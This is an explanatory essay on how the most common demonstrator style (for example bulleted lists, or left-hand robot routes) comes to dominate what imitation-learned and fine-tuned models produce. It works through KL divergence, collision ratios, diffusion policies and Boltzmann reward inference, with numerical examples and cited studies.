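# How the majority demonstrator's style becomes the learned objective

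## Several valid behaviours, one of them common

Developers train most AI systems partly to reproduce recorded examples of a task being done. The person or model doing the task in an example is called a demonstrator. Many tasks can be done equally well in several ways, but demonstrators rarely use each way equally often. One way can then fill most of the data without being any better than the others, and a system trained on that data may come to act as if the common way were the only acceptable one.

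Suppose a company wants a chatbot to answer everyday questions such as "How can I sleep better?" It collects 100 answers, all equally accurate, clear and useful. Eighty are bulleted lists and twenty are prose, because most of the writers it hired happened to like lists. The two formats are valid alternatives, meaning different behaviours that do the same task equally well in the same situation. Lists are the majority style.

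The 100 answers don't show why the split came out this way. Perhaps the company told everyone to write lists and twenty writers forgot. Readers may find lists a little easier. Or perhaps a different week's hiring would have produced eighty answers in prose. All three explanations are consistent with the same file, so training on that file alone cannot distinguish a rule from a preference or an accident.

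A model trained on the file might copy the split, so that about 80 of every 100 new answers are lists. It might instead write lists 95 or 99 times in 100, which is amplification, since the majority style then has a larger share in the model's outputs than in its training data. If the model writes a list even when the user asks for prose, or scores a list above an equally good paragraph when grading answers, lists have become a learned requirement.

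A model can amplify the majority style without learning it as a requirement, and vice versa. If 80% of the demonstrations use lists, a chatbot that writes lists 99% of the time but switches to paragraphs whenever someone asks has amplified the split without learning that lists are required. A chatbot that writes lists 80% of the time whatever the user asks for matches the split but wrongly ignores requests. Counting outputs therefore shows only whether a model copies or amplifies the split. Detecting a learned requirement takes a test in which the other style is equally good or someone has asked for it.

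*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety using the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If only format counts, two answers drawn from the company's file match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The collision ratio is the model's match probability divided by the data's. A ratio of 1 means the model has as much variety as the data, and a ratio above 1 means it has less. A model that writes only lists scores 1/0.68, or about 1.47. The ratio doesn't show which style is more common. A model that wrote prose 80% of the time would also score 1, so the share of each style must be reported with the ratio.

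### Rare situations and wrong answers

Researchers also use "imbalanced data" for a different problem, in which some situations turn up less often than others. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey, 2025) studied this problem with a simulated robot arm. In one task, the arm had to pick up a red block from the left, middle or right of a table. With 21 demonstrations for each position, it learned all three. The researchers then cut one position to 9 demonstrations and raised the other two to 27, keeping the total at 63, and success at the neglected position fell significantly. In a second task, the arm had to open a drawer if a light bulb was on and move a slider if it was off. Going from 15 demonstrations of each action to a split of 10 and 20 reduced performance on whichever action had fewer.

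In these experiments, there was always a correct move for the arm. A block on the left required a move to the left, however rarely the training data showed one. Parekh and colleagues point out that a behaviour's frequency need not match its importance, since rare cases may be the ones that matter for safety. The sleep question has no such safety-critical case. One writer answers it with a list and another with a paragraph, and both answers are valid.

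A minority can also be wrong. If twenty of the company's answers had recommended a large whisky at bedtime, nobody would want the chatbot to preserve that share. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that when human raters disagree because of random error, favouring the majority cleans up the data much as a vote would. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the paper's preference dataset, and much of that disagreement is thought to be noise.

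Real models lose variety among correct answers and variety due to mistakes at the same time. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) measured the two losses separately in Olmo 3, a family of language models with published data and intermediate versions. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and compared the variety among all answers with the variety among correct ones. On IFEval, a test of checkable instructions about form, about 83% of the lost variety was among correct answers. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the figure was 38%, and the rest of the loss came from making fewer mistakes. A fall in variety alone therefore doesn't prove harm, because that depends on which answers disappeared.

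These cases call for different remedies. When a situation is rare, giving its few examples more weight has a clear aim, and anyone can measure the result by checking whether the slider moves. In the robot experiments, weighting each behaviour equally did raise success. Giving wrong answers more weight teaches the error more thoroughly. Reweighting lists and prose changes how often each appears, but it can't raise a success rate because both formats already succeed. Someone has to choose the split, even if they choose 50/50, because the data can't determine what it should be.

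### Distributions, modes and KL divergence

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation; it does not store a rule such as "use a list". These probabilities form a distribution, and the mode is the most likely option, which for the sleep question is a list. Mode collapse means that a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few of the possible good answers. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from scores instead of examples, the model is usually called a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible action or answer a probability.

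Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. For each option it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, then averages these logarithms:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

The average is weighted by P's probabilities, so swapping P and Q gives a different number. The result is called the forward KL when the data comes first and the reverse KL when the model comes first. The table shows both for the company's 80/20 file, using natural logarithms.

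| Model's share of lists | Forward KL (data first) | Reverse KL (model first) | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.14 | 0.09 | 1.33 |
| 99% | 0.43 | 0.18 | 1.44 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.22 | 1.47 |

The last row matters most. Lambert (2025) derives in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training a model to predict example answers amounts to minimising the forward KL. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that this quantity grows without limit as the model's probability for any demonstrated alternative goes to zero. Imitation therefore penalises a model heavily for dropping prose altogether. The reverse KL never rises above 0.22 in this example, because its average gives no weight to prose once the model has stopped writing it.

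Reinforcement learning on language models commonly uses reverse KL as a penalty. The trainer deducts β times the reverse KL between the policy and a reference model, which is the model at the start of this round of training. A smaller β allows more movement. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. If the reference model has copied the 80/20 split exactly, then at β = 0.1 the total penalty for abandoning prose is about 0.02 points of reward, so a slight advantage in score for lists is enough to outweigh it.

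Textbook accounts, including Lambert's, add that forward KL pushes a model to cover all the modes of its target, while reverse KL lets it settle on one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that this contrast holds when a model is too simple to match the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can bring either divergence to zero by matching the target exactly, and both columns of the table reach zero at 80%. A large language model can easily represent a choice between two formats. For lists and prose, the direction of the KL matters less than the split that the whole training objective, including the reward, sets as its target.

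### Where frequency enters in training

Chatbots go through several rounds of training, and the balance between styles can shift at each of them.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, about 6 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. Before any writers are hired to demonstrate answers, the model is therefore already more likely to produce whatever form answers usually take in that text.

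Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, continues the same prediction task on prompts paired with example answers, like the company's 100. If every answer counts equally, the lists together carry four times the weight of the prose. The demonstrators are now often other models. According to Karouzos and colleagues, one version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million answers written by just two models. When so few models write the answers, one model's habit can be the majority style.

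Developers then collect comparisons, in which the model writes two answers to a prompt and a person or an AI judge picks the better one. If the model has copied the 80/20 split and draws its answers independently, 64% of the pairs contain two lists, 4% contain two prose answers, and only 32% compare the two formats. Raters may also favour text that feels familiar when quality is equal, a tendency known as typicality bias.

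A reward model turns these comparisons into a single score for any answer. Suppose the two answers in each mixed pair are equally good, and raters chose the list 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to score lists somewhat higher, but a single score can't show that raters chose the other answer 40% of the time.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, subject to the KL penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In both methods, the result depends on how often the reference model already produces each behaviour and on which one most raters prefer. Slocum and colleagues calculate that if the reference model finds two answers equally likely, 80% of raters prefer one of them, and β is 0.1, the best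 policy under either method gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. Their 80% is a share of raters' choices, not of written examples like the company's 80%. If raters liked both formats equally, their choices would not push the policy towards either one.

Some developers add further reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that here too, policies routinely end up on a few of several comparably good outcomes. It attributes this to the goal of maximising average reward as well as to too little exploration.

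The last step is sampling, which draws an answer from the finished distribution. Random draws from a model with an exact 80/20 split reproduce that split. Always choosing the more likely format produces a list every time, with no further training. A setting called temperature moves the model between these extremes.

The open models measured lost variety at more than one stage of training. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports that in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, variety fell at every step from the pretrained model through instruction tuning and DPO to reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues found a less regular pattern in Olmo 3. The version taught by two models lost 62% of the pretrained model's variety of meaning during instruction tuning and another 4% under DPO, then regained 4% in reinforcement learning. A sister version with more varied teachers lost 38%, 23% and 5% at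 the same stages. The two versions are not perfectly comparable, since the sister version started from the first one's instruction-tuned model. The Olmo 3 figures also measure only variety of meaning, and two answers can agree in meaning while one is a list and the other a paragraph.

Lambert illustrates a change in format with answers from Tülu 3, another open model, to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" After instruction tuning, the model replied in four paragraphs of prose. After DPO, it gave similar information at greater length, mostly in numbered and bulleted lists under bold headings. One answer from each version cannot establish how often the model uses each format, but the example shows that format can change considerably while content stays much the same.

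### Tone, format, length and hedging

Changes of this kind account for much of what users experience as a chatbot's character, such as how warm it sounds, how long its answers are and how often it says "perhaps". Developers choose some of these traits deliberately. Lambert describes character training, in which a lab shapes a model's manner by controlling the language in its training data, for instance by removing stock openings such as "Certainly". Anthropic first did this with Claude 3, aiming for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness.

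Other traits may have no such decision behind them. Professional workforces produce much of the preference data for popular models, and Lambert lists it as an open question whether these workers follow their instructions or their own values. He similarly attributes the length of chatbot answers to training that fits the average preference of many raters, who tend to like fuller answers, although not every user does. Hedging could arise in the same way if most of the people writing examples were cautious by temperament or because of their profession. OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents describing how they intend their models to behave, which give outsiders at least one way to check whether a trait such as the use of bullet points was intended.

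## What imitation learning takes from the frequency of a behaviour

A robot is driving towards an obstacle and can pass it on either side. Its steering value is −1 for left, 0 for straight ahead and +1 for right. In 100 demonstrations from the same starting point, people steered left 80 times and right 20 times, and both routes were equally quick and safe. The split matches the company's 80 lists and 20 prose answers, but steering is a number, so a learner can average it.

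Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. How the 80/20 split affects the policy depends on which predictions the policy can express and how the training objective scores poor ones.

### Three policies for one obstacle

Some policies can output only one steering value. Training usually minimises the squared difference between that value and the demonstrated ones, and the value with the smallest average squared difference is the mean:

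0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (+1) = −0.6

No demonstrator steered −0.6, so the robot veers left less sharply than anyone who passed on the left, and it will hit the obstacle if the obstacle is wide enough. How bad this compromise is depends on how the demonstrators split between left and right. If 95% of them passed on the left, the mean would be −0.9, which is nearly a proper left turn. An even split would give a mean of 0, and the robot would drive straight into the middle of the obstacle.

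A policy that gives each action its own probability avoids this problem. Suppose it turns left with probability q. Behaviour cloning then minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the demonstrated action:

−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

The minimum is at q = 0.8, so the policy copies the split. A language model works this way at every token. It can give 80% of its probability to openings that lead to a list and 20% to openings that lead to prose, without having to produce something halfway between them.

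A third policy turns left every time. It can result when the policy has room for only one action and the objective punishes it for doing things that no demonstrator did. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, explain both the averaging policy and the one-sided policy with a single family of objectives. An f-divergence takes the ratio between the demonstrators' probability p and the policy's probability q for each outcome, applies a convex function f to it, and averages the results using the policy's probabilities:

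D(p, q) = Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x))

Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the forward KL divergence, which behaviour cloning minimises, and f(u) = −log u gives the reverse KL.

To see how the two differ at the obstacle, suppose the demonstrated turns cluster around −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table compares three policies, each a single bell curve of that width, with a fourth that can use two curves.

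| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| One curve at −0.6 | 31.5 | 8.2 |
| One curve at −1 (left) | 39.5 | 0.22 |
| One curve at +1 (right) | 159.5 | 1.61 |
| Two curves, 80% left and 20% right | 0 | 0 |

Forward KL penalizes the policy for making demonstrated actions improbable. A curve on the left makes the right turns extremely improbable, so the single curve that minimizes forward KL lies between the two routes. This tendency to stretch over all the demonstrated behaviours is called mode-covering. Reverse KL penalizes the policy for taking actions that were improbable among the demonstrators, such as steering −0.6, which nobody did. The single curve that minimizes reverse KL therefore sits on the left route and ignores the right one, which is called mode-seeking.

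The reverse KL is ln(1/0.8) for a policy that always takes the majority route and ln(1/0.2) for one that always takes the minority route. The majority route has the lower divergence only because it is more frequent. Training may still end on the right, however, because a curve that starts near +1 would have to cross a region of much higher divergence to reach −1, and small downhill steps leave it where it is. Ke and colleagues therefore say that the chosen side depends on the starting point as well as on the mixture of behaviours.

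Ke and colleagues recommend reverse KL for demonstrations of this kind. They argue that many tasks need only one of the demonstrated solutions, and in their experiments reverse KL settled on one while forward KL produced unsafe compromises. That is a good argument for a robot that must not hit a tree, but not for someone who wants to keep the behaviour of the 20% who went right, because the safe policy never goes right.

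The contrast disappears once a policy can represent both routes, as the last row of the table shows. GX-Chen and colleagues showed the same for language models.

The divergence also describes only the ideal end point of training. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy against a classifier trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrators'. Ke and colleagues identify GAIL's objective with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which they class as mode-covering. They say that it blends the routes. Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues say in *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* (2022) that GAIL captures only some of the demonstrated behaviours, because adversarial training is prone to mode collapse. Both descriptions can be right if training does not reach the objective's minimum.

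### Behaviours that belong to different situations

The averaging at the obstacle has a close relative in the robot-arm research described earlier. Parekh and colleagues divide a demonstrator's behaviour into sub-policies, each used in its own set of situations. If sub-policy i supplies a share ρᵢ of the data, the behaviour-cloning loss is the sum of the separate losses, each multiplied by its share:

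L = Σ ρᵢ Lᵢ

They then take a very simple policy whose average action is a single number θ times the state, with θᵢ as the correct number for sub-policy i. After scaling the states to a common size, minimising the loss gives

θ = Σ ρᵢ θᵢ

The learned parameter is thus a frequency-weighted sum of the parameters for each behaviour. With θ₁ = −1 at 80% and θ₂ = +1 at 20%, it is again −0.6. The error is 0.4 for the common behaviour and 1.6 for the rare one, so the rare behaviour's squared error is sixteen times as large.

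A neural network isn't bound by this formula, since it can recognise the situation and respond differently in each. For networks, Parekh and colleagues offer a weaker result. No part of the loss can be negative, so ρᵢLᵢ cannot exceed the total L, and therefore

Lᵢ ≤ L/ρᵢ

Suppose training stops at a total loss of 0.1. The loss on a behaviour that makes up 80% of the data can then be at most 0.125. The limit rises to 0.5 for a behaviour with a 20% share and to 5 for one with a 2% share. A low total loss therefore guarantees little about a rare behaviour, although a network may still learn it well.

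The effect appeared in the robot-arm tests described earlier, which the researchers ran in CALVIN, a simulated tabletop. They repeated the training ten times for each dataset and measured success over 100 attempts. Success dropped most clearly when the scarce behaviour was opening the drawer (t = −6.7, p < 0.001) or moving the slider (t = −3.7, p < 0.01). For the three block positions, t was between −2.3 and −2.9.

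In these tests, the scarce behaviour made up a smaller share of the data and also had fewer examples, and 9 demonstrations of a block position contain less information than 21. Repeating the scarce demonstrations until the shares were equal brought success back to about the balanced level for four of the five behaviours, which suggests that the share itself matters. The exception was lifting a block on the right, where a switch often obstructed the arm and the robot probably needed more varied examples.

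Parekh and colleagues assume that the sets of situations do not overlap, so the behaviours they consider are never valid alternatives in the same situation. Because the two routes around an obstacle are, none of this shows that a policy will neglect the right-hand one. A policy that can express both routes does not have to average them.

Rarity still makes an alternative easier to lose. Halving a 20% route to 10% raises the forward KL from zero to about 0.044, while halving a 2% route to 1% raises it to only about 0.004. The best policy keeps the correct share in both cases, but the penalty for halving the rarer route is roughly eleven times smaller.

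### Whether diffusion and flow policies keep both routes

Robotics researchers have adopted policies that can, in principle, represent several routes at once. A diffusion policy starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a short sequence of actions remains. A flow-matching policy also starts with noise, but learns how to move it to an action. The same observation can lead to different actions depending on the starting noise, and *MARS Policy* (2026) gives this random start as the reason flow matching can represent several routes.

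An exact flow should preserve each behaviour's share of the demonstrations. Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove in *MOSS* that such a flow divides the starting noise into regions, one for each behaviour, and that each region has exactly the probability of its behaviour. At the obstacle, 80% of the starting noise would lead left. They add that in practice, imbalanced data, limited model capacity and a small number of steps can blur or distort these regions, sometimes to the point of collapse.

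In simple simulations, some policies reproduce the variety of routes in their demonstrations. *ODE Policy* (2026) tested a robot that could reach its goal through any of four gaps in a wall, with 50 demonstrations for each gap. After 20 passes through the data, an ordinary flow-matching policy spread its routes across the gaps as evenly as the paper's own method, and both almost always reached the goal. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) used four navigation tasks with up to 16 routes. A policy that could output only one path failed every time on all four tasks because it averaged the routes. Policies that could represent several paths covered nearly all the routes.

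Policies that covered the routes did not always follow them correctly. In the same study, the policies succeeded only 37% to 52% of the time on the two tasks with 16 routes. Datres and colleagues attribute this to the smoothness of the mapping from starting noise to action. If a small change in the noise can produce only a small change in the action, some noise values between those for two routes must produce a path between the routes, which may run into a wall. In an analysis of flow-based policies on these two tasks, about half of the interpolated starting points between routes gave invalid paths. A policy can avoid such paths by switching very sharply between routes or by dropping some routes.

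The same researchers tested a surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways. The averaging policy again succeeded 0% of the time. Another policy collapsed to a single grasp during training but still succeeded 85% of the time, so a high success rate doesn't show that a policy has kept both grasps.

Results on standard robot benchmarks look different. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) sampled many actions from trained flow policies at moments when several choices seemed reasonable. One of the tasks was Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position and can sometimes go round it either way. From a symmetric starting point, every sampled path went to the same side. They also replaced the policy's randomly sampled action with the average of 64 samples. If the samples had been split between two routes, averaging should have caused the same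 trouble as steering −0.6, but success fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T and from 0.99 to 0.97 on a kitchen task.

This is partly because the demonstrations in these benchmarks contain few alternative behaviours to preserve. Datres and colleagues estimated how many distinct ways of acting the demonstrations show in similar situations. The averages for five common benchmarks ranged from about 1.0 to 1.2, compared with up to 2.3 for the tissue-grasping data.

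Observations also rarely repeat. A robot's observation may be a camera image or a long list of positions, and two demonstrations almost never contain exactly the same one. Each observation therefore comes with a single action, even if people would have acted differently on another day. A policy can fit such data by treating left and right as the correct actions for two slightly different observations. It then treats a choice between alternatives as a set of separate situations, like the block positions in CALVIN.

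Pan and colleagues found that policies with no randomness completed the kitchen's subtasks in about as many different orders as the flow policies did, because small differences in what the robot observed led to different orders. Likewise, if demonstrators passed obstacles on the left 80% of the time, a robot could match that share across all its runs and yet always pass on the same side from any given starting point.

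Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, tested the role of scarcity directly. They built an artificial task with four equally common correct actions for every observation, and trained diffusion policies on 1,000 examples arranged in three ways:

- 1,000 observations with one action each
- 100 observations with ten actions each
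- 10 observations with 100 actions each

All three policies largely memorised their data. When given a training observation, a policy trained on one action per observation kept returning that action, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 hardly helped. With 100 actions per observation, the policy's valid outputs were spread evenly over the four actions. The single-action policy also matched the demonstrator once it had 100,000 examples, because it then had enough neighbouring observations to generalise from.

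The researchers then applied the idea to a simulated robot unloading boxes from a truck. They compared ordinary recordings with data in which the demonstrator planned ten different continuations from some moments. Both datasets had 370,000 examples. In one illustrated situation, ten draws from the policy trained on ordinary recordings all approached the same grasp, while ten draws from the policy trained on the second dataset reached three of the four available grasps. The second policy also gave better results when the robot generated several candidate actions and chose the best, because the search can only choose among actions the policy generates. Collecting the second dataset took about 30 times as much computation.

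A shortage of actions per observation can't explain every collapse. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the Push-T task with the block turned exactly halfway round, so that pushing it clockwise or anticlockwise was equally good. They paired every demonstration with its mirror image in each training batch, so the two directions were split exactly 50/50. All ten policies still collapsed to one direction. On average, a policy pushed the block in its dominant direction in 97.6% of attempts, and eight of the ten never pushed it the other way in 50 attempts. The dominant direction varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed.

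To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues computed an ideal noise-removing function directly from the demonstrations and ran it through the same sampling steps. It produced both directions about equally often, so the problem came from what the network had learned rather than from the sampling procedure. When two actions carry a lot of noise, they look alike, and the best prediction for both is close to their average. As the noise falls, the network has to respond more sharply to the small differences that remain. At the point where the two directions begin to separate, the trained networks responded only 5.6% as strongly as the ideal function. The researchers suggest that a small chance effect in training can then push almost every sample in the same direction.

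Left and right were equally common in all ten runs, so frequency did not cause that outcome. A robot that always goes left may therefore have learned from data in which left was no more common than right. The runs don't show how often a robot would settle on a route that made up 80% of its data.

In most of the controlled tests described here (the four gaps, the mirrored block and the artificial task), the alternatives had equal shares. These tests show whether a policy can keep several behaviours, but not whether a behaviour with a 20% share stays at 20%. Whether a policy keeps several behaviours depends on the amount of data, the number of actions recorded for each observation and the details of training. Ma and colleagues did train on a 10/90 split and could produce the minority behaviour on request more than 90% of the time, but their method labels each behaviour and lets the operator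 choose between them.

### Reading a reward from the split

A behaviour-cloning policy copies the demonstrators' actions. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward, a score for each possible behaviour, that would explain why the demonstrators acted as they did. The robot can then use these scores to choose actions, including in situations nobody demonstrated.

To infer a reward from choices, the learner needs a model of how people choose. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, describe the usual one in robotics, called Boltzmann rationality. People tend to choose options with higher rewards but sometimes choose others:

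P(a) = exp(βr(a)) / Σ exp(βr(a′))

The sum runs over all available options. Here β measures how reliably people choose the better option and is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they choose the best option almost every time.

At the obstacle there are two options, and dividing one probability by the other removes the sum:

P(left)/P(right) = exp(β[r(left) − r(right)]) = 0.8/0.2 = 4

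Taking logarithms gives the difference in reward:

r(left) − r(right) = ln 4/β ≈ 1.39/β

The left route is worth 1.39 points more than the right one if β is 1, but only 0.14 points more if β is 10. The demonstrations cannot show whether careless people were choosing between routes with a large difference in reward or careful people were choosing between routes with a small one.

A robot that maximises this reward goes left every time, whatever the value of β. Even with a 51/49 split, where the difference in reward is only 0.04/β, the robot would always go left, though the demonstrators did so only 51% of the time. This amplification comes from always choosing the highest score, not from fitting the reward. With the 80/20 split, a robot that drew its actions at random from the fitted formula would go left 80% of the time, as the demonstrators did.

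The inferred reward can also make the robot follow the majority behaviour when another option is better. Suppose β is 1 and the robot meets a new obstacle where the right-hand route is shorter, an advantage worth one point. If the robot has learned the 1.39 points as a general bonus for passing on the left, it will still go left. It gives up the shorter route for a bonus that may reflect only the demonstrators' habits.

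With only two options, the Boltzmann model cannot represent such a habit. If the routes have equal rewards, the formula gives 50/50 for every value of β. It can account for an 80/20 split only by giving the left route a higher reward. The model assumes that all the demonstrators want the same thing and that departures from the better option are random errors.

That assumption fails in different ways depending on where the split came from. Drivers who keep left out of habit are not comparing the routes. Drivers who were told to keep left are following instructions, and their choices would change if the instructions did. The split may also come from hiring. Suppose 80 of the drivers always go left, because they learned to drive where that is normal, and the other 20 always go right. The model assigns the whole group a mild preference for left that no individual driver has.

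Records of who gave each demonstration would help reveal the last case. If all the drivers shared one reward and made random errors, each would go left on about 80% of their trips over time. If the split came from hiring, each driver would take the same direction on nearly every trip. Pooled data without the drivers' names is consistent with both explanations.

### Counting near-identical options

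Another weakness of the Boltzmann model is that adding near-duplicate options distorts its predictions. If there are two equally good routes, one on the left and one on the right, the model gives each a probability of 50%. If two more routes are added on the right that are almost the same as the first, the model gives each of the four 25%. The predicted share of people going left falls by half, although the left route hasn't changed. Economists and psychologists call this the duplicates problem.

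The same error occurs when a learner infers rewards from choices. Suppose half of the people go left and the other half split evenly among three nearly identical routes on the right. Each right-hand route gets about 17%, a third of the left route's share, so the model assigns the left route a reward that is higher by (ln 3)/β. This difference arises only because the model counts the three similar routes as separate options.

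The way someone sorts the answers in the company's file could change the inferred advantage of lists, even though the answers, writers and readers stay the same. If the learner treats lists (80%) and prose (20%) as two options, the inferred advantage of lists is (ln 4)/β. But suppose the lists are split evenly among round bullets, dashes, numbers and bold headings. If the learner treats these as four separate options, each has the same 20% share as prose, and the inferred advantage is zero.

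Bobu and colleagues designed a correction for routes, which vary continuously and so always have near-duplicates. Their model, LESS (short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), divides the weight of each route by the amount of similar company it has:

p(route) ∝ exp(r(route)) / (total similarity to all available routes)

The reward here includes the factor β. The similarity of two routes falls smoothly as they differ more in features such as length or distance from an obstacle. Three identical routes each receive a third of the weight one would have alone, so together they count as a single option.

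To test which model describes people better, the researchers asked online participants to choose a path around an obstacle in the middle of a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% chose the left one. A second group saw the same left path but three similar paths on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that only 23% of this group would go left, while LESS predicted 47.5% again. The actual figure was 41%, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one. This is good evidence against counting every path separately, but with only 37 people in the second group, it is weaker evidence that LESS is exactly right. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

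Better predictions should lead to better inferences about reward. In simulations, LESS inferred reward better than the Boltzmann model when the simulated people chose as LESS assumes, but worse when they followed the Boltzmann formula. Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm carrying a coffee mug, with tasks such as keeping it away from a laptop. The learner could consider only a sample of the possible movements, so the researchers checked whether its conclusions changed between samples. For the laptop task, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model when it learned from one person's demonstration and considered 100 movements or fewer. The difference disappeared with larger samples.

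When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the result reversed and LESS became the less consistent method. They suggest that the Boltzmann model then relies heavily on the few demonstrations with unusual features, which makes its conclusions stable but not necessarily correct. LESS also depends on someone choosing the right features. For example, two answers that differ only in their bullet symbols count as identical if the features are accuracy and length, but not if they include punctuation.

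The correction removes the effect of how many versions of an option exist, but not the effect of how many people chose it. If LESS treats the four kinds of list as near-duplicates, it counts them as one option with 80% of the choices and infers an advantage of ln 4/β for lists. The inferred advantage is the same whether the writers believed lists were better or the company happened to hire people who liked them.

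## Whether instruction tuning copies or exaggerates the common style

Instruction tuning is behaviour cloning with tokens as the actions. Its loss, cross-entropy, is the same average negative log probability that the robot's policy was trained to minimise at the obstacle. For the company's file, this loss is lowest when the model writes lists 80% of the time.

Eighty lists do not simply outvote twenty prose answers, because an example changes the model less if the model already expected it. Suppose the first token settles the format, and the model currently starts a list with probability q. A list example raises the model's internal score for lists in proportion to 1 − q, and a prose example lowers it in proportion to q. Averaged over the file, the change is proportional to

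0.8(1 − q) − 0.2q = 0.8 − q

The score rises as q, the share of answers the model writes as lists, increases to 80%, and falls as q increases further. If the model already writes lists 95% of the time, the twenty prose answers together push q down almost five times as hard as the eighty lists push it up.

This holds if the model can represent the split, has enough examples to estimate it, and trains long enough to reach it. Each of these conditions can fail in real fine-tuning.

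### Tests with a known mixture

The most direct test is to fine-tune a model on behaviours in known proportions and count how often it produces each one. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) did this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, using multiple-choice questions and a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They invented several characters, each of which names itself in its answer and refuses certain questions. When two characters each supplied half the training answers, the model spoke as each one about half the time, averaged over five training runs. When three characters supplied 80%, 15% and 5%, the model spoke as the first one 78% of the time.

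That is copying, to within two percentage points. The characters are not valid alternatives, since one may refuse a question that another answers, but fine-tuning did not reward correct answers, so this difference could not favour any of them. The self-introductions also made the choice of character unusually clear, whereas a real writer's style shows up in many small decisions, some of them well into the answer.

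Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found something similar in models trained from scratch. Each mathematics problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed the same false rule, models of four sizes gave the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8% of the two solutions' combined probability. Being true gave the correct solutions no advantage, and most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter.

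Krestnikov also tried a 20/80 mixture, in which 80% of the solutions followed the false rule. The model then ranked the false solution above the correct one in 90% of pairs. This doesn't show amplification from 80% to 90%, because the ranking doesn't measure how often the model would write the false solution. A model that gave the false solution exactly 80% of the probability on every problem would rank it first in 100% of pairs.

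Frequency mattered less when the errors were random. With four different random errors for each correct solution, the correct one made up 20% of the data, but an 86-million-parameter model gave it about 36% of the probability. The model could predict the correct solution from the problem, but not which error would appear. Ordinary prediction training can thus give a minority behaviour more probability than its share of the data if it is more predictable than the majority.

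### Too few examples

Suppose the company's 100 answers are a random sample from a large pool of writers, 80% of whose answers are lists. The share of lists in the sample typically differs from 80% by about four percentage points. If the company had collected only ten answers, there would be an 11% chance of getting no prose. Training adds further randomness, for instance through the order of the examples.

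Skobelev and colleagues work out how such errors affect variety. Imagine repeating the whole process many times, with new data each time. Let pᵢ be the true probability of option i, and let bᵢ be the bias, which is the model's average probability for that option minus pᵢ. The average collision ratio is then

1 + [variance + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ] / Σ pᵢ²

The variance measures how much the model's probabilities differ between repetitions, summed over the options. Neither the variance nor the squared bias can be negative, so they can only make the model more repetitive. The last term in the brackets, the alignment term, is positive if the model tends to give common options too much probability and negative if it tends to give them too little. The table gives these terms for three sets of models fitted to an 80/20 split.

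| Share of lists in the fitted models | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Average collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% in half of them, 90% in the rest | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 90% in all of them | 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.21 |
| 60% in all of them | 0 | 0.08 | −0.24 | 0.76 |

The models in the first row are right on average but still slightly too repetitive, because a model at 90% gains more matches than a model at 70% loses. Fine-tuning can also leave a model too varied, as in the third row. This can happen when the model starts out using both formats about equally and sees too few examples to change much.

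To measure the three terms, Skobelev and colleagues invented two languages whose exact probabilities they knew. For each language, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes. In the first language, the models started from random settings and spread their probability over about a thousand tokens. With the fewest training examples, the models were still too varied, but at most of the larger sample sizes they were too repetitive.

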